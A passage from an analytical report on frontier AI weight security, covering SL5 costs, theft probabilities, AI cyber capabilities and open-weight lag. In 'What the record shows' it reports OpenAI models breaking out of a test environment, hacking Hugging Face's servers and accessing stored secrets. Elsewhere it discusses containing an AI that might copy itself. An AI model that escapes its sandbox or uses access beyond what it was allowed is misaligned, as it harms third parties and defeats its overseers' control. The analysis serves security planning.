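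If these losses grow in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $1.8 billion from a three-month delay and $5.5 billion from a year's delay. The three-month delay would cost almost as much as a 5% premium on the entire site, and the year's delay would cost considerably more than a 10% premium. A developer might save money by paying more for security equipment that arrives on time.

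Higher hardware prices have a smaller effect than long delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it, would cost the 100-megawatt site $172 million. Secure chips that raised equipment costs by the same amount would cost the site about as much as a three-month delay.

These estimates should not be applied to every security project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that the trends in their model are more reliable than the individual figures. They also studied delays in general, mainly from permits and power connections. A typical US project takes about 24 months from approval to running its first chips, and builders who install shielding during that time may not delay the opening at all. But if expensive chips have already arrived and sit idle until a security inspection, the loss could be larger than the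 model's estimate.

IAPS says that building security into a facility from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and that some features are impossible to add afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some improvements should be fairly quick with coordinated effort, but that securing supply chains and facilities would likely take years.

### Paying for the option of SL5

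A developer can prepare for SL5 without adopting all of it now, by buying the parts that take years to obtain and postponing the restrictions that slow down daily work. Thiergart and colleagues take this approach and want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gave an earlier target of three to six months.

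The early purchases would include suitable buildings, chips with the right features and a system for vetting staff. Nevo also recommends small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. These would be used to test the technology before anyone commits to full-scale construction, and could serve as emergency storage for a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. Nevo argues that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because no one has to use all of them immediately.

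An invented example shows why buying the long-lead items early can be attractive. Suppose a one-gigawatt site has a 30% chance of needing SL5 in three years. Full SL5 costs $3.8 billion up front and reduces the site's output by $850 million a year. Buying only the long-lead items now costs $0.8 billion, and finishing the work later costs another $3 billion. If the site then needed SL5, a developer that had prepared nothing would pay $5 billion to convert it and lose another $5.5 billion from a one-year delay.

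| Strategy (all figures invented except the price of delay) | Cost before SL5 is needed | Further cost if it is needed | Expected total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SL5 now | $6.4 billion | None | $6.4 billion |
| Long-lead items now | $0.8 billion | $3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| No preparation | None | $10.5 billion | $3.2 billion |

The option costs less than no preparation if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 11%. It also costs $4.7 billion less than full deployment, but the table leaves out the harm from thefts that full deployment would prevent. Security is weaker during the first three years and during the six months it takes to switch SL5 on. Since a developer can't recover stolen weights, the option is much less valuable if nobody recognizes a dangerous model in time.

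The developer also has to be willing to use SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect it to be used mainly by a company approaching fully automated AI research. At that point, the weights may be most valuable and the company most afraid of slowing down. But they also expect a growing share of such a model's value to come from internal research instead of sales. If so, cutting the model off from the internet would sacrifice less revenue than isolating a popular chatbot.

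### Slower research

At a one-gigawatt data center used for research, each 1% loss of productivity wastes about $85 million a year, if the research is worth what the data center costs to run. A 10% loss would cost as much as a 10% premium on everything in the data center. The experts RAND interviewed gave widely varying estimates of these losses at SL4 and SL5, and the measures they expected to harm productivity and collaboration were among the most controversial.

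Safety research could suffer some of the loss, and some researchers worry that it would suffer the most. Much current work on controlling and monitoring AI involves testing the most capable model available. Under strict security, fewer people could use that model, and they might have to wait for approval before each experiment. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can require large amounts of internal data that researchers may no longer be able to move elsewhere. They may also be unable to use the strongest models to speed up their own work.

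Good design can preserve some of the speed of ordinary research. Thiergart and colleagues would allow interpretability research inside the Weight Enclaves and let AI systems run experiments outside them, in confined environments on the wider research network. But their draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves and requires staff to test and sign all code before using it there. This could seriously slow researchers who normally adjust an experiment every few minutes.

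Some of the most burdensome restrictions protect research ideas rather than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at the top levels to conflict more with productivity when it protects ideas, because people share ideas in conversations and documents. They note that a company could aim for level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Most of its researchers could then still discuss their results, but a rival could still steal the ideas and use them to build its own model.

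Another reply is that the same restrictions slow the development of more capable models, leaving more time for safety work. Suppose a dangerous model is 24 months away, and strict security slows capability research by 20% and safety research by 30% (invented figures). The model then arrives after 30 months, and safety researchers have done 21 months' worth of work at their normal pace. They lose three months of progress, instead of the roughly seven they would lose if the model still arrived after 24 months. This reply works only if competitors slow down too, or if the secured company is far enough ahead that its own progress determines when the model arrives.

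Strong isolation also has a safety benefit even if nobody tries to steal the weights. Thiergart argues that containing an AI system that might try to copy itself elsewhere could give researchers more time, even though no containment would hold a superintelligent system indefinitely. The slower research that comes with isolation may be justified for a model that could cause mass casualties, but for a less dangerous model it could easily outweigh the benefit of moving from SL3 to SL5.

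### Would secure weights encourage a race?

Better security could also make countries more eager to build powerful AI first, because the winner's lead would last longer. If a rival can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short lead and losing is less serious.

Stronger weight security increases the value of winning an AI race. Let G be the value of winning instead of losing without theft, and let θ be the probability that the loser quickly steals the model and catches up. If theft removes the whole advantage, the expected value of winning is (1 − θ)G. Reducing θ from 50% to 10% raises this value from 0.5G to 0.9G, an increase of 80%. Governments might respond by spending more or taking greater risks to win.

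But theft can also make a race worse. *AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and intensify the competition. The Carnegie Endowment paper on data centers argues that democracies face more pressure to cut corners on safety in a tight race than when they have a clear lead. On this view, security helps because it stops a rival from suddenly closing the gap.

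Both arguments can be right, because they concern different stages. Governments may race harder at the start if they expect a lead to last, and the leader may then be able to take more care once it has a lasting lead. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the competitors are and whether the leader uses its extra time for safety. There is no good estimate of either effect, so a dollar value would be falsely precise.

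The racing argument also applies mainly to security that can stop states. SL3 is aimed at criminals and insiders, so it should do little to change whether a government expects to be able to steal a rival's model. Even at SL5, a losing country could catch up by stealing research ideas or developing its own model, so weight security alone can raise the value of winning only by a limited amount.

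## How likely is theft by each class of attacker?

No one has published a yearly probability of weight theft for each attacker tier. The closest substitutes are expert scores that RAND published with its security levels in 2024. Turning the scores into probabilities requires assumptions about how often attackers try and whether one failed attempt makes the next more likely to fail.

### What RAND's scores measure

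RAND listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights and sorted them into nine categories. Four categories cover digital break-ins: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing the main security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach data or networks, physical entry, supply chain attacks, and human sources such as bribed employees. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods in the real world.

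Experts then rated how feasible each method is for each attacker tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They saw tentative scores, suggested changes and debated some of them in workshops, though most commented on fewer than half of the methods. RAND describes the results as a rough center of opinion, not a mathematical average.

Each score is roughly the chance that a single operation using that method succeeds, assuming the most capable attacker in the tier and an average technology company with SL1 security as the victim. An operation counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if several more steps remain.

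A high score therefore doesn't mean that theft is likely in a given year. If a theft takes three steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each, the whole theft succeeds 12.5% of the time. If the attacker has two independent ways to complete each step, each with a 50% chance of working, this rises to 42%. The scores don't show how many steps a particular theft would take or how often anyone tries. Frontier developers are also probably better defended than the company RAND asked about.

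RAND used the scores to design its security levels. If a method scored above 1 for a tier, the matching level had to include a defense against it. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer worried only about criminals could skip the defenses against those eight.

The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also mostly agreed about digital break-ins, but gave very different answers about physical entry, supply chains and human sources. They agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain. Estimates for criminals are therefore more reliable than estimates for states. RAND warns that its scores may be too low for both, because attackers keep inventing methods that defenders don't know about.

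### How small chances add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |

The 95% standard that Dean uses covers attempts to steal the weights in under two months. One attacker who keeps trying gets six such periods in a year. If the company only just meets the standard and the periods are independent, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26% a year. With four equally capable attackers, it is 71%, even though the company meets the standard for its level.

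Independence between periods is a strong assumption, because an attacker who fails in January may fail in March for the same reason, or may have learned something useful. The table keeps the chance of theft in the first two months at 5% and changes only how the periods are related.

| How the six periods are related (invented cases) | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| There is a 5% chance that the attacker can always get in; otherwise it never can | 5% |
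| There is a 10% chance of a hidden weakness, which gives the attacker a 50% chance per period | 10% |
| The periods are independent | 26% |
| The attacker learns, and its chance rises by 2 percentage points each period | 47% |

Criminals who retry the same tools are probably closer to the first two rows. The last row may fit states better, because they can build up access over a long operation. An OC5 operation can last years, so a two-month test covers only a small part of it. Noticing a failed attempt may also help the defender close the gap.

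Attempts on different companies can also be correlated. If several developers use the same chip or cloud software, one flaw could expose them all. The expected number of thefts might be the same as if the flaws were independent, but more years would have few or no thefts and a few years would have many.

The number of attempts is even harder to estimate than the chance that each succeeds. RAND's definition of OC4, which Dean uses, includes a figure of more than 100 such operations a year worldwide, but not how many are aimed at AI companies. Motives give some indication. Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that a thief generally couldn't profit by selling public access to a stolen model, because the thief would lack the hardware and scale to compete with the developer on price. Criminals could still demand a ransom or sell the weights to a government, but they have easier ways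 to make money. A state that wants the model for its own military or research has a stronger reason to try.

### What forecasters expect

Dean drew partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. He reports a strong consensus on whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030, and interprets it as a sign that companies are far from secure against states. Respondents also agreed that AI companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. These attendees may worry about theft more than other security professionals do, but they also know more about it.

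The poll question covers several years and every frontier developer in the United States, so it doesn't give a yearly probability for one company. If the respondents' answer amounted to 90% (an invented figure) over the nearly five years from the forecast to 2030, the yearly chance that a state steals from at least one developer would be about 39%. The chance for any one developer would be lower.

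In late 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL2, because roughly 1,000 employees at each could probably interact with the weights, and thought Google might be at SL3. In Dean's scenario, the leading American company reaches SL3 in 2026, mainly by restricting high-bandwidth connections out of its data centers. China then steals its most advanced model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month, the company moves to SL4, and a top-priority government effort takes about a year to get from SL3 to SL5. Dean considers this one plausible path and doesn't assign a probability to the theft.

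The forecast includes an estimate of how many employees are spies or victims of coercion, which is useful for thinking about insiders. Dean starts from about 0.5%, roughly the rate among the most important employees of the Manhattan Project, and has it peak at 1% in 2026. Dean applies these rates to staff who know valuable research ideas, but the same arithmetic works for access to weights:

| Employees with access | Chance of at least one compromised employee, at 0.5% each |
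|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 20 | 10% |

Cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, as some of RAND's experts recommended, could therefore make a large difference. It would help less than the table suggests if a foreign intelligence service concentrated on the 20 people who still had access. A compromised employee could also be stopped before they finish copying the file.

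Public forecasting questions add little evidence about how likely theft is. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system* covers theft or leaks from a frontier lab before 2030, but only six people had made forecasts by December 2024. Its wording would also count the leak of a small, outdated model.

### Can anyone stop a determined state?

Some supporters of SL5 describe the goal as an 80 to 90% chance of keeping the weights safe for two years, even if stealing them is among a leading state's top three cyber operations. That equals a theft risk of about 5 to 11% a year.

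This is a much stricter standard than Dean's. A company that just meets Dean's standard against a state has a 5% chance of losing its weights in each two-month period of continuous attempts. If the periods are independent, its chance of losing them over two years is 46%. To lower the two-year risk to between 10% and 20%, it has to cut the two-month risk to between 0.9% and 1.8%. Two people who both say they want SL5 could therefore disagree about the acceptable two-month risk by a factor of three to six.

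Critics say no one can give a file that people are using 80% protection for two years. They argue that RAND's measures leave out some standard espionage techniques, and that the only reliable defense would be not to create the model. They also expect companies to adopt something weaker than SL5 and call it equivalent.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "priority". Supporters mean one of a state's top cyber operations of the year, whereas critics initially took it to mean a goal as important to the regime as its survival. Critics still consider the narrower version unrealistic. *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, but doesn't call it unrealistic.

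The objection about adoption is probably the stronger one for a company that serves the public. A model that runs in an isolated facility with fixed software is easier to protect than one that hundreds of researchers modify every day, so 80% protection may be possible only for the isolated model. Experiments can't settle this because no outside tester can imitate a thousand-person operation that lasts for years. A budget for SL5 should therefore include a substantial chance that the company ends up with something closer to SL4.

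### What the record shows

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found none a year earlier either, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted show that weights can leak, but they are weak evidence about how well a company can protect its weights from determined thieves.

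The closest case in 2026 involved AI systems instead of human hackers. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, which hosts AI models and data, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

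On Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, fourteen forecasters in September 2026 put the chance of confirmation that these agents took any OpenAI weights at 7%. A theft that nobody discovers or announces would resolve as a "no". The incident doesn't fit neatly into RAND's tiers, because the attacker was software that the developer was running.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that states haven't stolen anything. RAND says most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes simulated attacks in which a US government team gained deep access to two organizations' networks, and only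 one organization noticed the initial intrusion.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the yearly chance of state theft is either 5% or 30%, and we initially consider both equally likely. Three years then pass with no publicly confirmed theft.

| Share of thefts that become public | Probability that the 30% rate is correct, after three quiet years |
|---|---|
| All | 29% |
| One in five | 46% |

If only a fifth of thefts become public, three years without a publicly known theft barely change our initial 50% estimate. The lack of known thefts is probably better evidence about criminals than about states, because criminals would often reveal a theft by demanding a ransom or publishing the weights, while a state has good reasons to keep it secret.

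States have stolen closely guarded secrets before. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, China stole many of the plans and designs for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion to develop. The summary of the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* cites breaches of most US government agencies and of Iran's secret nuclear program. These cases show that large budgets and strong motives don't guarantee security. We can't estimate a success rate from them, because we rarely hear about operations that failed.

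### How AI changes the attacker tiers

RAND sorts attackers into tiers mainly by their people, time and money, and AI can replace some of the people. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested AI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to get the information needed to take over the research section's administrator account.

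AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved this cyber test in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had taken five months to design, build and secure the test network.

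| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra is well within the $1,000 budget of OC1, the amateur tier. A budget of $10,000, the limit for OC2, would pay for about 59 runs. But the test doesn't show that an amateur could steal a frontier model for $168. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists conditions that made it easier than a real attack:

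- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responding to the intrusion.
- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- One of Windows' built-in security features was off, and the software lacked the latest updates.

The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services. The task ended when the model obtained the administrator's password data, whereas a thief who wants weights also has to find a file of several terabytes and get it out unnoticed. However, AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

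The speed of improvement may matter more than any single test result. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier simulation of an attack on a weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed the much harder simulation in every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. That rate means an almost sixfold increase in a year, and later models have exceeded it.

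AI models still seem unable to carry out the most difficult attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any "Elite" ones. This suggests that AI is currently better at giving amateurs professional skills than at giving criminals the abilities of a leading intelligence agency. AI also helps less directly with bribery and physical entry than with hacking.

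Attackers need a model that will cooperate. People who use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's servers face the safeguards that AISI switched off, but open-weight models could give attackers similar abilities fairly soon. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models lag frontier models by about four to seven months in AISI's tests. If that gap stays the same, people could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between about March and June 2027. A state may not have to wait, since it could train its own model or use one it has already stolen.

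AI can raise the probability of theft by making each attempt more likely to succeed and by lowering the cost of attempts so that attackers can make more of them. If a criminal group has a 2% chance of success per attempt and goes from 2 to 20 independent attempts a year, its yearly chance of success rises from 4% to 33%. But 20 runs of the same model against the same network are far from independent, so the real increase would be smaller. Developers can also use AI to find their own weaknesses first, helped by their access to the source code and the strongest models.

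### Yearly probabilities for the calculation

The estimates below are for one leading US developer in 2027, with security around SL2 or SL3. "Non-state" covers criminals, terrorists and insiders acting on their own. The success rate for non-state attempts comes from Dean's definition of SL3, which is a standard rather than a measurement. The other estimates are judgments made for this comparison.

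| Thief | Case | Yearly chance of theft | How the estimate works | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state | Low | 1% | One serious attempt every five years, with a 5% chance of success | Success rate: Dean. Number of attempts: judgment |
| Non-state | Middle | 5% | One attempt a year, with a 5% chance of success | Same |
| Non-state | High | 20% | About four independent attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success | Same |
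| State | Low | 5% | 10% chance of a sustained attempt, which succeeds half the time | Judgment |
| State | Middle | 25% | 50% chance of a sustained attempt, which succeeds half the time | Judgment |
| State | High | 60% | 75% chance of a sustained attempt, which succeeds 80% of the time | Judgment |

The non-state estimates could be too low if the developer is still at SL2, or if AI has already made criminals more capable than RAND assumed in 2024. They could be too high if criminals have little interest in weights.

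The middle estimate for states is close to the 26% implied by Dean's standard, but partly by coincidence. The 26% assumes that a state tries all year and that the developer only just meets the standard against it. Today's developers probably fall short of that standard, which raises the risk, but a given developer may not face a sustained attempt every year, which lowers it.

If the middle estimate had applied in 2025 and 2026, there would be a 44% chance that a state had already stolen weights from any given leading developer. If that seems implausible, a lower estimate would be more appropriate, although the lack of public confirmation isn't a strong reason to choose one.

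Moving from SL2 to SL3 would mainly reduce the estimates for theft by non-state attackers. If a developer reached the stricter version of SL5, with an 80 to 90% chance of keeping its weights from being stolen for two years, the middle estimate for states would fall from 25% to between 5 and 11%. That would cut the expected harm from state theft by roughly 60 to 80%.

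## How much harm does a theft add to what would happen anyway?

The expected yearly loss from theft is the yearly chance of a theft multiplied by the harm the theft adds. Suppose a criminal group steals a frontier model in March, and in June it could have downloaded an equally good one for free. The theft gives the group that capability three months early. We count the damage the group does before June in T, the harm from theft, and the damage it does afterwards in B, the harm that would have happened anyway.

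### Harm per month and months gained

The harm a single theft adds is roughly

**extra harm per month × months gained**

The extra harm from a theft is the harm the thief does with the stolen model, minus the harm the thief would do with the best alternative it already has. The theft gives the thief an advantage from the day the stolen copy starts working until the day the thief could get a similar ability another way.

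In an invented example, a criminal group does $10 million of damage a month with an older open-weight model and would do $30 million with a stolen frontier model, so the theft adds $20 million a month. The last column uses a 5% chance of non-state theft per year, the middle estimate above.

| Months gained | Harm the theft adds | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60 million | $3 million |
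| 12 | $240 million | $12 million |

Both figures are far below the $425 million a year that a 5% security premium would cost at a one-gigawatt data center. Preventing this kind of theft would justify that premium only if the thief could do far more damage.

The formula works best for crimes that continue month after month, such as ransomware. A terrorist group may want to carry out only one attack, and the theft may just let it attack in March instead of June. The theft then adds harm only if society would have been better prepared in June, or if the group would have given up or been caught by then. The formula can underestimate the harm from states, because research that a state does with a stolen model is still useful after the months that the formula counts.

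### How far behind are open-weight models?

For criminals and terrorists, the most important alternative to a stolen model is usually an open-weight one, so how many months sooner a theft gives them a capability depends mainly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best proprietary ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time between the release of the first proprietary model with the same score on a general index and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, since no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, but criminals have no reason to limit themselves to American models.

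Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, so the dates show what a thief would have gained by stealing that model:

| When the stolen copy of Claude Fable 5.1 starts working | Days gained before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out |
|---|---|
| 60 days before Anthropic released the model | 124 |
| On the day of release | 64 |
| 30 days after release | 34 |
| 90 days after release | 0 |

The first row matters because developers finish and use models before releasing them. Raschka compares only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Someone who steals an unreleased model gains the time before its release as well as the public lag.

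Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The lag also varies by skill, and in hacking these models were six to seven months behind in October, according to the latest measurement listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score may also not reflect how useful it is for crime, because Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training data.

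The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, based on two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that test one skill, but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against a whole network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025, it measured lags of six to ten months.

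Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. If the private tests are the better guide, a thief's lead over open models would last nearly twice as long as the public scores suggest.

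The calculation can reasonably use a lag of three months as the low value, six as the middle value for hacking, and ten as the high value. There seems to be no comparable measurement for biology, where the lag could be quite different.

### Distillation and stolen ideas

A company or state can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a weaker model on answers collected from a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows that distillation has spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for a model from Alibaba.

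Distillation is only a partial substitute for theft. Reuters says distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model, but can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced computing power. It also requires access to the stronger model's answers, so it usually can't begin until the developer releases the model. Someone who steals an unreleased model gets the complete model, and gets it earlier than distillation would usually allow.

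Criminals are unlikely to distill a frontier model themselves, but they benefit when a company does so and publishes the resulting model. People disagree about how much distillation shortens the open-weight lag. According to AsiaOne, a US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Commentators at Lawfare also doubt that distillation explains the whole change. If the official is right, a successful crackdown on distillation would lengthen the lag, which would make stolen weights more valuable.

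Stolen research ideas are a more serious substitute, at least for a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of stealing them, including six that were not in the earlier RAND study of weights. For example, a spy can draw an idea out of a researcher in conversation, read it over someone's shoulder or get it from a former employee. Their experts thought even amateurs could use several of the methods, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

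Each year, better algorithms have roughly tripled what the same amount of computing power can do. A state that gets a year's worth of ideas early can therefore train as if it had three times as many chips. It can also use the ideas again for its next model, whereas stolen weights give it one model that soon becomes outdated.

But the state still has to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of algorithms offsetting a shortage of hardware. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one final training run, but outside analysts estimated that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A criminal gang with the same ideas could do little except sell them to someone with more resources.

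Banerjee suspects in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too. In that case, the weights mainly save the thief the time and cost of a training run. If that run would have taken four months (an invented figure), stealing the weights puts the thief about four months ahead, even if the thief would have needed two years without the secrets.

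Rivals eventually catch up with any fixed level of ability even if they steal nothing. For example, training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). The same progress lets the biggest spenders train better models, so they usually stay ahead. Any one theft therefore gains a limited number of months, but thieves have another chance to gain some with each new frontier model.

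### How much computing power does the thief have?

A thief needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal group could rent those, but people limited to consumer hardware, such as a gaming computer, have to wait for smaller models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that these match the frontier within a year or less.

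Computing power affects the two parts of the formula in opposite ways. A thief with few chips could not have trained the model itself, so it may gain many months. But it can run only a few copies, so it does less extra harm in each month. A leading state can run far more copies, but it probably has good models of its own and gains less time. The worst case may be a state in between, with enough chips to use a frontier model widely but too few to train one soon.

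Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights could be less valuable if inference (running the finished model) is expensive. He supposes that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much inference to get better answers. Stealing the weights then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and he says that cost has been falling about fourfold a year. The thief still has to pay for inference, and anyone using the model on the scale of a leading company would spend much more on inference than on training.

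The first assumption has not held. The data behind Epoch AI's comparison include an estimate that Grok 4, from 2025, took about 24 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, though Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative. A thief who steals a recent model may therefore avoid a far larger training cost than Ord supposed. The same data support his point that old abilities become cheap to reproduce. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored much higher than GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of its training computation.

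Prices in 2026 suggest that Ord is right about large users but wrong about small ones. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a price of $10 per million output tokens, half that of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* measured about 77 tokens per second. At that price and speed, one copy generating text nonstop for a year would cost about $24,000, excluding input tokens.

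| User (numbers of copies invented) | Copies running nonstop | Cost of output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 10 | $240,000 |
| State research program | 100,000 | $2.4 billion |

The criminal group's bill is within the $1 million RAND allows for a single OC3 operation. The state's bill is more than ten times the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra in 2023. Both bills are based on public prices. A thief running its own copy would avoid paying the developer's profit but would probably use its hardware less efficiently.

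AISI's tests also show that the cost of inference is a weak obstacle to small-scale crime. A simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. None of these costs would deter a group that expects to extort even a few thousand dollars.

Ord notes that costly inference makes open-weight models less dangerous as well as stolen ones, since users of both have to pay to run them. It therefore lowers both B and T, and doesn't necessarily favor societal defense over weight security. It does change who benefits most from a theft, because users who can afford more inference get better answers from the same weights. A stolen model is therefore more valuable to a rich state than to a small gang.

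### Criminals, rival states and careless users

T combines three kinds of harm that depend on different alternatives, so a single number of months won't do for all of them.

| Harm | Main attacker tiers | Main alternative to theft | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | OC1 to OC3 | Open-weight models | Small once the group can run a few copies |
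| Loss of a strategic lead | OC4 and OC5 | The state's own models, helped by distillation and stolen ideas | Large |
| Careless deployment | Mostly OC4 and OC5 | Careless use of the thief's own or open-weight models | Large |

A thief can fine-tune away a stolen model's refusals and misuse it for hacking or weapons work without the developer watching. The thief's head start is usually no longer than the open-weight lag, the time until a similar model can be downloaded. For some crimes, the head start is already close to zero. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as believing that nobody can now restrict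 powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

The harm per month is harder to estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that it would not stay high for long, because governments would react strongly to the first serious incidents. The post notes that the median number of deaths in known bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero, and predicts that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. The main counterargument, which the post also gives, is that attempts are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The argument that governments would limit the harm is therefore more convincing for hacking, where attacks happen every day, than for biology.

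**Loss of a strategic lead.** A state is likely to want a model for its own military, intelligence or research. Banerjee thinks the most valuable target is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, and gives the hypothetical example of one that makes it five times as fast. Suppose a state's own models already double its research speed, and it steals such a model three months before it could have a similar one. In those three months it does 15 months' worth of research at the ordinary pace instead of 6, so the theft puts it 9 months' worth further ahead.

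The gain is much smaller if the state is short of chips. If the stolen model makes the state's research only 2.5 times as fast, the state gains 1.5 months instead of 9.

We don't know what a month of a country's lead is worth, but we can calculate the value that would justify a given security budget. Suppose strong security costs $425 million a year and cuts the chance of state theft from 25% to 8%. The security pays for itself if a theft would do at least $2.5 billion of damage. If a theft gains the state nine months, that is about $280 million per month. A government that considers AI central to its military position might well value a month more highly than that, while a company that counts only lost profits might not.

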